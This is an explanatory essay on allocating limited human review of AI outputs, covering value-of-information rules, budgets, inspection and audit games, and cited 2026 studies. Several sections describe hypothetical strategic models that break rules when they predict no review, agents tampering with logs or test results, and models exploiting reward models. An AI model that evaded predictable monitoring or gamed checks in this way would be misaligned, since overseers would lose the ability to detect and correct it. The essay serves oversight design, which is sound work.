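The most serious objection is that information gain doesn't account for harm. If the overseer is equally unsure about a tool that writes product descriptions and one that deletes files, reviewing either yields the same number of bits. The formula also doesn't distinguish failures from acceptable outputs. If the overseer's estimates carry the weight of 100 earlier reviews, a type of task that fails 99% of the time yields 0.006 bits per review, the same as one that fails 1% of the time.

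An automatic block might suit a task that nearly always fails, but it doesn't work for the high group in the running example. Suppose 1,000 earlier reviews have established that about 30% of the group's outputs are failures. Another review would give the overseer about 0.0007 bits of information on the group's failure rate, so an overseer who wanted to learn failure rates would review almost anything else. But only review can separate the 30 failures from the 70 acceptable outputs. Without it, the overseer has to let the failures through or block everything.

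The general method that Chaloner and Verdinelli described can account for harm, because the overseer can replace information gain, measured in bits, with any other measure of usefulness. As Huan and colleagues recount, the statistician José Bernardo showed in 1979 that information gain is the right measure for someone who must report probabilities and is scored by the logarithm of the probability they gave to the truth. An overseer who must decide which outputs to block, or whether to withdraw a model, has different things at stake.

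## Reviewing the cases that would change a decision

A value-of-information rule selects the reviews that should most improve a decision. The overseer lists the available actions, such as releasing or withholding an output, and states the loss from each action if the output is a failure and if it is acceptable. In *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), Raiffa and Schlaifer showed how to value a sample this way before taking it, and Ronald Howard developed the idea further in 1966.

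The value of a review is the expected loss of the best act now, minus the expected loss of acting after the review, minus the cost of the review. If *u* is the unknown, *y* the verdict, *c* the cost of the review and *L*(*d*, *u*) the loss from act *d*, then

value = min E[*L*(*d*, *u*)] − E[min E[*L*(*d*, *u*) | *y*]] − *c*,

where each minimum is over the possible acts. In the first term, the overseer has to pick one act without knowing the verdict. In the second, they can pick a different act after each verdict.

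Leaving aside its cost, a review never has negative value. As Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, a decision-maker can always ignore what they learn and do what they would have done anyway. The value is zero if the overseer would do the same thing after every possible verdict, because the expected loss is then the same with or without the review. Suppose company policy forbids agents to delete a certain database, so the overseer will block the command whatever a reviewer thinks of it. A review might reveal a lot about why the agent tried, which could inform a decision about retraining, but it has no value for the decision about the command.

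### Four outputs and three rankings

Suppose releasing a failure causes a loss of 100 and withholding an acceptable output causes a loss of 10. If *p* is the chance of failure, the expected loss without review is 100*p* for releasing the output and 10(1 − *p*) for withholding it. These are equal when *p* is 1/11, or about 9.1%, so the overseer should release outputs below that point and withhold those above it. A perfect review removes both losses, so its value before subtracting the resources it uses is the smaller of 100*p* and 10(1 − *p*), the loss the overseer would otherwise have accepted.

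| Chance of failure | Best act without review | Entropy (bits) | Value of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | Withhold | 0.29 | 0.5 |
| 50% | Withhold | 1.00 | 5 |
| 9% | Release | 0.44 | 9 |
| 2% | Release | 0.14 | 2 |

An overseer who ranks these outputs by risk reviews the 95% output first. Ranking by entropy puts the 50% output first, and ranking by value puts the 9% output first. Without review, the four outputs have a total expected loss of 16.5. One review reduces it to 16 under the risk ranking, 11.5 under the entropy ranking and 7.5 under the value ranking.

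The 95% output comes last because the overseer can withhold it unread and will almost always be right. Top-score review assumes that every unreviewed output goes out. Under that assumption, each review is worth 100*p, so ranking by risk is correct. The assumption fits offline monitoring, where it is too late to withhold anything.

In the running example, a review is worth 7 in the high group, 2 in the middle group and 0.1 in the low group, so the overseer should review the whole high group and 100 outputs from the middle group, just as under top-score review. Without any reviews, the best policy would be to withhold the high group and release the rest, with an expected loss of 5,300. The 200 reviews reduce this to 4,400. An overseer following a value-of-information rule keeps reviewing the high group after learning how often its outputs fail, whereas one following a rule for learning failure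 rates does not.

The cost of a review limits which outputs are worth checking. If a review costs 3, the chance of failure must be between 3% and 70%. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) derives a similar rule for an AI agent that can either act or ask a person. The agent should ask when its chance of being right is below 1 − (cost of asking)/(cost of an error). If asking costs 3 and an error costs 100, this threshold is 97%, which matches the lower limit of 3% on the chance of failure. This second rule has no upper limit because its agent can't drop the action.

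*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also tests a rule for when agents should interrupt people. An agent with an unclear request compares how much a clarifying question should improve the result with the burden on the user. This method matched or beat the best confidence thresholds tuned by hand for each of four tasks: a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. Its advantage reached 1.36 points of utility when questions carried a high penalty.

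### Information gain as a special case

A short calculation shows why information gain suits someone who only has to state a probability. Suppose the overseer must report a probability *q* that an output is a failure. The loss is −log₂ *q* if it is a failure and −log₂(1 − *q*) if it isn't, so a confident mistake costs a lot. If the overseer believes the chance is *p*, the expected loss is

−*p* log₂ *q* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *q*).

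This expected loss is smallest when *q* equals *p*, where it is the entropy H(*p*). The expected loss is therefore the prior entropy before the review and the average posterior entropy after it, and the difference is the expected information gain. For a perfect review of one output, the gain is H(*p*), so the entropy column in the table gives the value of each review to a forecaster.

Bernardo (1979), in *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, proved that under certain conditions only a logarithmic score leads to maximizing expected information gain. According to a later exposition with the same title, the score must reward people for reporting what they really believe, depend only on the probability they gave to what turned out to be true, and be smooth. Bernardo considered information gain a reasonable thing for scientists to maximize because they often have no clear idea how useful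 their results will be. An overseer who decides whether to release or withhold outputs usually has a clearer idea. They care which side of 9.1% an output falls on, so the difference between 50% and 95% doesn't affect what they do.

Other loss functions lead to other rules. Amin and colleagues show that if the task is to estimate a number and the loss is squared error, the value of information is the expected reduction in variance. Neyman's rule minimizes the variance of the estimated failure rate, so it is also a value-of-information rule for an overseer who is deciding which failure rate to report.

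### Which parts of an output to check

Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, use squared error to decide which parts of an AI assessment a person should redo. An AI model scores a long document on several aspects, a person then assesses a few of them, and a statistical model combines everything into an overall score. In the simplest version of the method, the value of asking a person about an aspect is

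(relevance)² × (residual variance).

Residual variance is how much people's assessments vary after accounting for the AI's scores. Relevance is how strongly that remaining variation affects the overall score.

This can differ a lot from asking where the AI is most wrong. If the AI always rates clarity 0.2 too high, the statistical model can subtract 0.2, and a human check adds nothing. If the AI gives nearly every document the same score for rigour while people's scores range widely, a human check may add a lot, even if its scores are right on average.

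The researchers tested the rule on 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2019 and 2021. They divided peer review into ten aspects and tried to predict the average score that reviewers gave each paper on a ten-point scale. Predictions based only on GPT-5-mini's assessments were off by about 0.70 points on average. Human assessments of all ten aspects reduced the error to 0.481. Combining the AI's assessments with human assessments of the three aspects that the rule selected gave an error of 0.475. With two other AI models, the error with three human-assessed aspects was within 0.013 points of the error with all ten.

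Simpler rules did much worse. Choosing the two aspects where the AI and people were likely to disagree most made errors 0.08 to 0.14 points larger. Choosing by relevance alone was significantly worse than choosing at random in 11 of 18 comparisons.

When limited to three aspects, the rule always picked originality, significance, and whether the evidence supports the claims. A fixed list of those three did equally well, so the study supports working out in advance which parts of an output people should check, but gives no evidence for changing the list from paper to paper. An AI model extracted the study's human assessments from existing reviews, and the same reviewers had given the scores that the researchers were predicting. In a stricter test, the researchers used one reviewer's assessments to predict the other reviewers' scores. Three aspects then closed 89% to 95% of the gap between using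 the AI alone and adding all ten human assessments, compared with 94% to 98% in the original test. Matching past scores doesn't show that the decisions were good, and Tan and colleagues make no claim about time saved, since a reviewer still has to read the paper.

The rule never selected ethics. Fewer than 4% of reviews discussed it, so it explained almost none of the variation in scores. An overseer could miss rare but serious problems, such as an agent tampering with its own logs, in the same way. Tan and colleagues recommend that an organisation name such aspects in advance and always have a person check them. In their data, doing this for ethics required one more human assessment and changed the prediction error by less than 0.01 points.

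### Fitting reviews into a budget

When reviews take different amounts of time, the overseer faces a knapsack problem, the task of packing the most valuable set of items into a limited space.

The usual shortcut is to rank outputs by value per minute and review them in that order. Suppose a reviewer has an hour. Output A is worth 7 and takes 20 minutes, while outputs B and C are worth 9 each and take 30 minutes each. Ranking puts A first, so the reviewer checks A and B for a total of 16, with ten minutes left over. Reviewing B and C would be worth 18. The shortcut's total is never below the best possible total by more than the value of the first output that doesn't fit. That difference is trivial in a day of 200 reviews but can matter if each review takes hours.

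Park and colleagues tested a ranking of this type, which multiplies the risk that an answer is wrong by how severe the error would be and how easily a reviewer could correct it, then divides by the cost of the review. They built 720 answers from public sets of questions about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them correct and half containing known types of error. They compared this ranking with one that used risk alone, with a budget of 144 reviews (20% of the answers).

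| Measure (lower is better) | Ranked by risk | Ranked by review value |
|---|---|---|
| Share of wrong answers not reviewed | 0.605 | 0.600 |
| Share of wrong answers not corrected | 0.881 | 0.716 |
| Severity-weighted share of wrong answers not reviewed | 0.549 | 0.668 |

Both rankings selected about as many wrong answers as 144 reviews could cover. But reviewers could correct about 102 of the wrong answers selected by review value, compared with 43 of those selected by risk. The review-value ranking found nearly all the altered numbers, which a reviewer can look up in the source table. It selected none of the answers that stretched a finding beyond its scope.

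The improvement depends on assumptions about which errors people can repair. Park and colleagues rated how easy each type of error was to correct and used fixed rules, rather than human reviewers, to decide which corrections succeeded. When they raised the ratings by 0.2, the advantage disappeared: ranking by review value left 88.8% of wrong answers uncorrected, compared with 88.1% for ranking by risk alone. When they changed the ratings at random by up to 0.3, ranking by review value still did better in 84% of trials.

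The measure of success matters even more, because it gives no credit for catching an error that the reviewer can't correct. In practice, the reviewer could withhold the answer. The last row of the table shows that the review-value ranking left more of the severe errors unread, so an overseer who can withhold bad answers would have done better here with the risk ranking. Review value would suit a service that has to answer every question, where a reviewer can help only by supplying the right answer.

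### Reviews that are useful only together

Suppose an agent has changed two files, and the change works only if both are correct. Each file independently has a 50% chance of being faulty, so the change has a 75% chance of failure. With the same losses as before, the overseer should withhold it, at an expected loss of 2.5. If a reviewer checks one file and finds it correct, the chance of failure falls to 50%, and the overseer should still withhold the change. If the reviewer finds the file faulty, the change is certain to fail, and the overseer should again withhold it. Reviewing either file alone therefore doesn't reduce the expected loss, but reviewing both reduces it by 2.5, because the overseer can then release the change if both are correct.

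A rule that looks only one review ahead would check neither file. Amin and colleagues describe the same effect in medicine. If a disease is very rare, a doctor's examination and an AI's analysis may justify treatment together but not separately. They prove that having one piece of information can multiply the value of another by any factor from zero upwards. The factor falls towards zero when both pieces rest on the same evidence, as when a reviewer reads only the monitor's summary.

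To plan ahead, the overseer works backwards from the end. At each point, they compare the expected loss of acting now with the cost of one more review plus the expected loss of continuing optimally after it:

*V* = min{loss of the best act now, min [cost of the review + E(*V* after the review)]},

where the inner minimum is over the reviews that the remaining budget allows. If each file costs 0.5 to review, the calculation goes as follows:

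1. If the first file is faulty, the overseer withholds the change and loses nothing.
2. If the first file is correct, withholding the change would have an expected loss of 5. Reviewing the second file costs 0.5 and removes that loss, so the overseer should review it.
3. Before any review, the plan therefore has an expected cost of 0.5 for the first file plus a 50% chance of another 0.5 for the second, or 0.75. That is much better than withholding the change unseen, which costs 2.5.

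The plan is also better than always reviewing both files, which would cost 1. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) applies this calculation to AI agents that must decide whether to check stored information before relying on it. The agents don't run the full calculation, which the paper uses only as a standard for judging simpler rules.

Exact planning quickly becomes impractical because there are so many possible sequences of observations. Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton (2013), in *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information*, note that analysts have therefore usually assumed that they will make only one more observation. Some rules for AI agents simplify the problem in a similar way. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), a junior model chooses between handing a task to a more reliable senior model now and finishing it alone. The rule leaves out the option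 of working a little longer and then deciding.

BatchBALD's guarantee for greedy selection doesn't apply here either, because it relies on diminishing returns. In the example with two files, the second review adds more than the first. *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2014) shows that the value of information generally lacks diminishing returns, since it may take several observations to change a decision. In one of the paper's experiments, where finding an exact solution was feasible, a program could ask experts about six positions in a stretch of DNA to locate the edges of a certain type of region. The optimal plan led to 25% fewer errors than greedy selection.

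Heckerman and colleagues proposed a faster approximation that estimates the value of many observations together. The combined evidence from many observations approximately follows a bell curve, so an analyst can estimate the chance that it will be strong enough to change the decision without going through every possible sequence. An overseer can use the same idea to compare whole blocks of reviews, such as 20 from one group and 20 from another.

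Ignoring how errors combine can also make a review look too valuable. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Better Confidence Improve a Knowledge-Graph Audit?*, had language models extract facts from documents and then simulated audits of those facts. A reviewer could check one fact or check an entity, such as a person or company, that many facts shared. A simple rule ranked entities by their chance of error times the number of facts that used them. But correcting the name of a company doesn't repair a fact that also gives the wrong relationship. When facts came from many documents, the simple rule left 4.0 to 4.7 percentage points more of the wrong facts in place than a plan that counted only complete repairs. The overseer may not need a complicated model to avoid this, since a plan that treated the errors as independent but still required every part of a fact to be right did about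 as well.

### Decisions about the whole system

Reviews can be worth far more when they inform a decision about a whole deployment. Suppose the overseer must decide today whether to pause the model tomorrow and return to an older one, which would lose 20,000 in usefulness. The overseer thinks there is a 10% chance that the monitor has a serious blind spot, in which case 10% of the low group are failures. Tomorrow's low group would then contain 800 failures, for a loss of 80,000. Without the blind spot, it would contain eight, for a loss of 800. Ignoring the other groups, the expected loss from continuing is 8,720, which is less than 20,000, so without further evidence the overseer should keep the model running.

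A single failure in a random sample of 20 from the low group would raise the probability of a blind spot to about 60%, and the overseer should then pause. The table shows the value of reviews for this decision, including losses from false alarms.

| Prior probability of a blind spot | One review of the low group | 20 reviews of the low group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 583 | 4,928 |
| 0.3% | 0 | 106 |

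Moving 20 reviews from the middle group loses only 40 in value, since each was worth 2. With a 10% prior, checking the low group is worth far more, because it could lead the overseer to pause the model.

The lower row shows another case where looking one review ahead fails. If the overseer thinks there is only a 0.3% chance of a blind spot, one failure wouldn't justify a pause, so a single review is worth nothing. Two failures among 20 reviews would justify a pause, and the 20 reviews together are still worth more than the 40 they displace.

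*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates how much testing a decision to release a model requires. Suppose releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the model is initially as likely to be safe as unsafe. The developer should release it only if the evidence reduces the odds that it is unsafe to 1 in 100. By the paper's calculation, this takes at least 915 tests if the harm occurs once in 100 uses, 9,204 if it occurs once in 1,000, and 92,097 if it occurs once in 10,000. With fewer tests, the developer should delay even if every result is clean. A budget of 500 tests would therefore have no value for this decision unless someone could continue the testing later.

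*Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies a manager who must find the best of several set-ups, such as different chatbots or routing policies. An AI judge scores every case cheaply, but it may favour some set-ups over others, and the researchers prove that no number of its scores can then guarantee the right choice. Their method requests human reviews mainly where the judge is least reliable and the choice is still open, and stops once one set-up is clearly ahead. In a test on classifying customer-support tickets, it found the best model in all 40 trials and reduced the cost of human review by 90%, without needing a precise estimate of how good the worse models were.

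### When the costs are guesses

The overseer doesn't need to know exactly how bad it is to release a failure, because the ranking depends only on the ratio of that loss to the loss from withholding an acceptable output. Anyone who withholds outputs above some level of risk is acting as if they had chosen a ratio, even if they refuse to state one. A threshold of 50%, for example, makes sense only if releasing a failure is exactly as bad as withholding an acceptable output.

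The overseer can instead use a sensitivity analysis to find how much the ratio could change without changing the decision. The results for the four outputs are as follows.

| Cost of releasing a failure ÷ cost of withholding an acceptable output | Output to review first |
|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 95% chance of failure |
| 0.1 to 5.6 | 50% |
| 5.6 to 45.5 | 9% |
| Above 45.5 | 2% |

The example used a ratio of 10, but the 9% output remains the best choice even if the true ratio is 15 or 40. The 95% output comes first only if withholding an acceptable output is more than ten times as bad as releasing a failure.

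The choice in the day's pool of 10,000 is more stable. At ratios below 35, the overseer should review the whole high group and 100 outputs from the middle group. Between 35 and 980, they should withhold the high group without reviewing it and use all 200 reviews on the middle group. Above 980, they should withhold everything by default and use the reviews to release outputs from the low group, which are the most likely to be acceptable.

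When an overseer misjudges how bad each kind of error is, most of the added loss comes from the outputs that nobody reviews. Suppose the overseer assumes a ratio of 10, but withholding an acceptable output really causes a loss of only 0.2, which makes the ratio 500. Their expected loss is 4,400, when it could have been about 1,147. Almost all of the difference comes from releasing the unreviewed middle group instead of withholding it. Withholding that group while keeping the same 200 reviews would reduce the loss to about 1,153. An overseer who is unsure of these losses should therefore spend more effort on the default policy for unreviewed outputs than on the exact order of the review queue.

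The overseer can test other inputs in the same way. In the decision about pausing the model, moving 20 reviews to the low group is worthwhile if the chance of a blind spot is more than about 1 in 840. The overseer may be confident that the chance is higher than this, even though they can't know it precisely.

Checking every combination of values is impossible when many numbers are uncertain. *Which LLM for Which Work?* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) describes a shortcut for a company that must assign language models to different kinds of work within a budget. The company first finds the best assignment using its current estimates of quality. It then recalculates using the least favourable plausible estimates, which are lower for every chosen model and higher for every alternative. If the same assignment is still best, no plausible estimate would change it, and the company can stop measuring. If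 a different assignment is best, the company should measure only the models and tasks on which the two assignments differ.

With the range of error that Khosravi and Huo measured in real AI judges, this test confirmed the assignment in only 1 of 210 cases. Collecting more scores from the same judge doesn't narrow that range, because the judge's bias affects every score. An overseer may similarly find that different plausible costs and failure rates support different decisions, and will then need better evidence about those costs and rates.

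*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) estimates how the expected harm from AI-assisted cyberattacks depends on who may use the most advanced models, though it treats its dollar figures as illustrative. As of June 2026, it estimated that the harm from public access was above the acceptable range and that from use only within the company was clearly below it. Access for vetted customers could be acceptable if independent audits showed that safeguards such as monitoring and identity checks worked well enough. If these estimates are roughly right, auditors should concentrate on the safeguards for vetted customers, where their findings could change the decision.

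## Keeping reviews unpredictable to deter misconduct

The methods described so far for choosing which outputs to review can fail if whoever produces the outputs adapts to them. We call a model strategic if its behaviour depends on which outputs it predicts people will review. Suppose a strategic model deliberately breaks a rule (a violation) whenever it predicts that nobody will review the output. If the overseer always reviews the 200 most suspicious outputs, a model that can predict its suspicion scores can commit violations in the other 9,800 without having them reviewed.

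Game theorists recommend that an overseer in this position commit in advance to a review probability for each kind of output, and keep secret which outputs are randomly selected. The model may have access to these probabilities, but it can't predict whether anyone will review a particular output. Catching violations is mainly a means of deterring them.

### The inspection game

Mathematicians first worked out this theory for arms control. In a game that Melvin Dresher analysed in 1962, an inspector has fewer inspections than days. The inspectee sees each inspection as it happens and wants to commit one violation undetected.

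The simplest case has two days and one inspection. If the inspector plans to come on Monday, the inspectee should violate on Tuesday. The inspector should then switch to Tuesday, in which case the inspectee should switch to Monday. As von Stengel (2016) explains in *Recursive Inspection Games*, one side would always gain by changing its plan, so both have to randomise.

Suppose the inspectee gains 1 from a successful violation and loses 1 if caught, with the opposite effects on the inspector. Let *p* be the chance of an inspection on Monday. Violating on Monday gains the inspectee 1 − 2*p* on average. Waiting gains them *p* on average, because they can violate safely on Tuesday if the inspector has already come, and otherwise they obey the rules. The inspector does best by making these two gains equal, which means setting *p* to 1/3. The inspectee then gains 1/3 on average, but would gain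 1 if they could predict the inspection day.

If a caught violation ends the game but carries no further penalty, the best plan makes every possible set of inspection days equally likely. Applied to outputs instead of days, this plan is uniform random sampling. Von Stengel also proves that the best inspection odds don't depend on how many violations the inspectee intends or has already got away with, as long as each penalty is proportional to the reward for that violation. This is useful to an overseer, who can't know about violations in outputs that nobody reviewed.

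### Why it helps to commit first

In 1966 Michael Maschler showed that the inspector can do better by announcing the odds of inspection and leaving each decision to a random device that others can check, such as a roulette wheel. This helps when a caught violation is bad for both sides. That is usually true in AI oversight, where catching sabotage is better than missing it but worse than having no sabotage at all.

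Suppose the inspector now loses 0.5 when a violation is caught. Without commitment, the inspectee violates on Monday with probability 2/3, and the inspector's expected loss is also 2/3. If the inspectee violated less often, the inspector would prefer to save the inspection for Tuesday. If the inspector instead commits to a one-in-three chance of inspecting on Monday, the inspectee gains nothing by violating that day, and a slightly higher chance makes obeying strictly better. The inspector then loses only when the inspection happens on Monday, because the inspectee violates on Tuesday. The expected loss falls to 1/3.

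The commitment has to be binding. An inspector who could ignore the wheel would skip Monday's inspection because the inspectee obeys that day, and an inspectee who foresaw this would break the rules.

In Maschler's solution, the inspectee obeys only while inspections remain. Similarly, an overseer who reviewed outputs as they arrived and visibly used up the budget by noon would encourage violations in the afternoon. The overseer can avoid this by drawing the sample after the day's pool is complete, or by giving each output an independent 2% chance of review as it arrives. With the second method, the number of reviews would vary from day to day, typically by about 14 either way, but the chance of review would never drop to zero.

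### Audit games

An audit game lets the inspector choose the punishment as well as the odds. The main example in Blocki, Christin and colleagues (2013), *Audit Games*, is a hospital whose employees may look at patients' records without a good reason. The hospital sets a chance of audit for each target and a punishment *x* for violations that it finds. An employee who knows both then picks the most profitable violation. If the chance of auditing target *i* is *p*ᵢ, and the violation is worth *A*ᵢ to the employee when audited and *U*ᵢ when not, the expected gain is

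*p*ᵢ(*A*ᵢ − *x*) + (1 − *p*ᵢ)*U*ᵢ.

Harsh penalties hurt the hospital too, because they make the workplace fearful. If they didn't, the hospital could threaten the most severe penalty and audit very little.

Suppose an agent can gain either 4 by tampering with a security log or 1 by tampering with a test result. The overseer can review only one of the two. If a reviewer catches the tampering, the agent gains nothing and incurs the penalty. The table gives the odds of reviewing each that minimise the agent's expected gain.

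| Penalty | Chance of reviewing the log | Chance of reviewing the test | Agent's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 20% | 0.80 |
| 1 | 71% | 29% | 0.43 |
| 2 | 67% | 33% | 0 |

If the overseer always reviewed the log because it is the more serious target, the agent could tamper with the test result and gain 1. The best review probabilities make the two targets equally attractive to the agent, since otherwise the overseer could do better by shifting some probability to the more attractive one. At a penalty of 2, the agent can't expect to gain from either violation, so a higher penalty would add downsides without deterring anything more.

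Blocki and colleagues want the rule to work even when it is public, as a good encryption method does, so that only the result of the draw has to stay secret.

Real reviewers also differ in what they can judge. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2014) extends the model to several auditors who can each check only some targets. Suppose only two reviewers understand cryptographic code, and together they can review 20 outputs a day. If the pool contains 400 such outputs, the average chance that one is reviewed is at most 5%, however many other reviewers the overseer employs.

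Public agencies have used the closely related theory of security games to schedule air marshals, Coast Guard patrols and security at Los Angeles International Airport. Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, propose using it for AI oversight. The strategic parties they consider are mainly people, such as annotators who deliberately corrupt training data. They cite evidence that corrupting 1% to 5% of the human preference data can shift a model's behaviour. Random review suits this problem well. If 1% of the comparisons in a data set are corrupt, a random sample of 200 has an 87% chance of including at least one, although a reviewer still has to recognise it. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the payoffs in such games are hard to estimate, because they depend on how much damage each corrupted item would do.

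### How much review it takes to deter a violation

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to a solver model, which produces answers, and a second model, which chooses which answers to audit. The solver receives a reward *r*ᴬ if its answer passes an audit or is not audited, and a lower reward or penalty *r*ᴹ if an audit finds misconduct. Misconduct also earns the solver Ω, whether or not the answer is audited.

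With an audit probability of *p*, good conduct earns *r*ᴬ, and misconduct earns Ω + (1 − *p*)*r*ᴬ + *p r*ᴹ on average. Misconduct stops paying when

*p* ≥ Ω/(*r*ᴬ − *r*ᴹ).

If the gain from misconduct is 1 and the gap between reward and penalty is 20, auditing 5% of answers is enough. The overseer in the running example can review only 2% of outputs at random, so the gap has to be at least 50. Mistaken verdicts raise the required rate. If audits reject 80% of bad answers but also 5% of good ones, an audited answer is only 75 percentage points more likely to be rejected if it is bad, and a gap of 20 then requires auditing 6.7% of answers.

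Deterrence depends on the chance that a violation itself will be reviewed, not on the average review rate for the pool. Under top-score review, a violation that the monitor scores low has no chance of being reviewed.

Agarwal and colleagues therefore propose combining flags with random review. A judge, who may be a person, reviews every answer the auditor flags and each unflagged answer with a small fixed probability. The random draw happens after the answer and the flag are final, and neither model can see it. If random review exposes a missed violation, both the solver and the auditor can be penalized, so an auditor that never flags anything won't score well.

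In the running example, the overseer could review the 100 outputs in the high group and a random 100 of the other 9,900. This would catch 30.5 failures on average, compared with 32 under top-score review. If the monitor flags 39% of violations, the same share as for failures in general, a model that can't predict which violations will be flagged faces about a 40% chance of review, and a gap of 2.5 is enough to deter it. The chance is only 1% for violations that a model can predict the monitor will miss, so deterring those takes a gap of about 100.

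### Good behaviour weakens the case for auditing

The auditor has incentives too. Suppose it earns *r*ᶜ for catching misconduct, pays *r*ᶠ for auditing a good answer, and pays *r*ᵃ for every audit. If a share *g* of answers are good, an audit is worthwhile only when

*g* ≤ (*r*ᶜ − *r*ᵃ)/(*r*ᶜ + *r*ᶠ).

If a catch is worth 10, a review costs 1 and reviewing an acceptable output carries no extra cost, random reviews cost more than their catches are worth once more than 90% of outputs are acceptable. In the running example, 99.24% of outputs are acceptable, so a catch would have to be worth at least 132 times the cost of a review for catches alone to justify random reviews.

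If both sides follow these incentives, neither constant good behaviour nor constant auditing can last. Frequent audits make misconduct unprofitable, but once behaviour improves, audits seem wasteful and the auditor cuts back, which makes misconduct profitable again. With the numbers above, in the only equilibrium, misconduct occurs in 10% of answers and the auditor checks 5%. Doubling the gap between reward and penalty to 40 halves the equilibrium audit rate but leaves misconduct at 10%, because the level of misconduct depends only on the auditor's payoffs. This result, known as the paradox of penalties, may overstate the problem. Agarwal and colleagues cite laboratory experiments in which higher penalties reduced inspection, as predicted, but also affected offenders more than the theory predicts.

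An overseer can avoid the cycle by committing to a fixed review rate. A month of random reviews may turn up no violations because the reviews deterred them, but a manager who sees that result may be tempted to cut the reviews.

### A test with coding models

Agarwal and colleagues tested their approach by training two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder, a model with 7 billion parameters, as a solver and an auditor. The solver either wrote a Python program for a task or declined. The auditor saw each program and either wrote a test meant to expose a bug or declined. The researchers ran the programs on known test cases to check which were correct. Between rounds of training, a controller chose one of eight sets of rewards and penalties for both models, favouring those that had recently worked well.

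The researchers counted a hallucination whenever the solver submitted a wrong program instead of declining.

| Training method | Hallucinations as a share of all responses |
|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 61.9% |
| Both models, adaptive rewards | 28.6% |
| Both models, fixed default rewards | 59.8% |
| Both models, fixed rewards of 0 or 1 | 60.8% |
| Solver only | 62.2% |

The adaptive rewards reduced hallucinations by 52% compared with the fixed default rewards, the best of the three baselines. Much of the reduction came from the solver declining more often, but it tended to decline tasks it was more likely to get wrong. When the researchers forced it to attempt the tasks it had declined, 86% of its programs were wrong, compared with 58% when they forced it to attempt every task. On a separate set of programming problems, its hallucination rate was 57%, compared with 84% for the model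 trained with rewards of 0 or 1, but it solved fewer problems. Each method had only one training run, so some differences may be due to chance.

Under the fixed default rewards, the auditor had almost stopped testing by midway through training, when it declined to test 99.7% of programs. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the solver's improvement, which left the auditor with too little reason to test. That can't be the whole explanation, since almost 60% of the solver's responses to the validation tasks were still wrong at the end of training. The auditor earned 1 for catching an error but lost 2 for an invalid test, so declining may have been the safer choice.

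The experiment is evidence that the rewards for checking matter, in addition to the rewards for answering. It provides little evidence about whether a human team can deter misconduct by reviewing a small random share of outputs, because the auditor saw every program the solver submitted.

### Budgets too small to deter

Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, consider an agency that pays people according to what they report about themselves and can audit only some of them. Suppose 10,000 applicants can each claim a benefit of $100, $200 or $300, and anyone whom an audit finds to have made a false claim must pay $1,000. The critical number of audits is

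number of applicants × (highest benefit − second-highest benefit)/penalty,

which comes to 1,000 here. With fewer audits, no policy can rule out an outcome in which everyone claims $300. If the agency has 200 audits and everyone does so, a false claim has at most a 2% chance of audit and an expected penalty of $20, but it brings $100 more than the next benefit. Das and colleagues prove that the agency should then spend all its audits on the highest claims. The audits no longer deter people, but they recover some of the money.

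Far fewer audits would be enough if everyone started out honest. Suppose 8,000 applicants are entitled to $100, 1,500 to $200 and 500 to $300. Auditing just over 10% of the $200 claims and 20% of the $300 claims, about 250 audits in total, would make every false claim unprofitable. But if everyone claims $300 at once, 250 audits cover only 2.5% of the claims, and lying is profitable. The threshold is higher, at 1,000 audits, because the agency has to prepare for the worst outcome that the applicants' incentives can sustain.

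An overseer who reviews only flagged outputs could be overwhelmed in a similar way. If the overseer can review 200 outputs a day and the monitor flags 100, the overseer can review them all. If many copies of a model misbehaved at once and the monitor flagged 5,000, each flagged output would have only a 4% chance of review.

Das and colleagues prove that the agency can do just as well with fixed audit rates announced in advance as with rates set after seeing the day's claims. This holds if the agency can buy any number of audits at a fixed price and penalties don't grow faster, in proportion, than benefits. The proof doesn't cover a hard limit such as 200 reviews a day. For that case, the researchers study only policies that respond to the claims, since a fixed plan could assign more audits to a category than it has claims.

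In the model, doubling every penalty lets the agency halve its audit rates without changing anyone's incentives. The model assumes a very large population, audits that never err, and people who weigh a penalty by its size multiplied by its probability.

### What counts as a penalty for a model

The penalty for an employee can be the loss of pay or a job, while for a model in training it is a lower reward, which makes the behaviour that led to it less likely. Agarwal and colleagues use "incentive" only in this latter sense, so the model doesn't have to know or reason about the audits.

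After training, a reviewer's verdict affects the model only if the developer acts on it, for instance by retraining the model, restricting its access or withdrawing it. These measures could deter a model only if it predicted them and acted to avoid them. Some models behave differently when they appear to recognise a test, but that doesn't show that they would consider a 2% chance of review and the retraining that might follow.

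In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested how different audit rates affect training. They trained small models, with about 1 to 2 billion parameters, to earn high scores from a reward model that they could exploit. Some learned to invent details about things that don't exist, because the reward model gave higher scores to confident specifics. In an audit, two more reliable reward models scored the answer instead, and the trained model was penalised if the original score had been much too high.

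In the experiment, frequent audits with small fines worked better than rare audits with large fines, even when the expected fine was the same. For example, auditing 20% of answers gives the same expected fine as auditing 2% with a fine ten times as large. With the expected fine held constant, a tenfold increase in the audit rate raised the model's win rate in AI-judged comparisons by about four percentage points. Rare audits with large fines were barely better than no audits.

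Rare audits may give the models too little to learn from. The models learned by comparing eight answers to the same prompt, and at a 2% audit rate only about 15% of these groups would contain an audited answer. Frequent audits also gave more answers a reliable score, which is an advantage unrelated to deterrence. Even so, the result is a warning for an overseer who can review only 2% of outputs and hopes to make up for it with a gap of 50.

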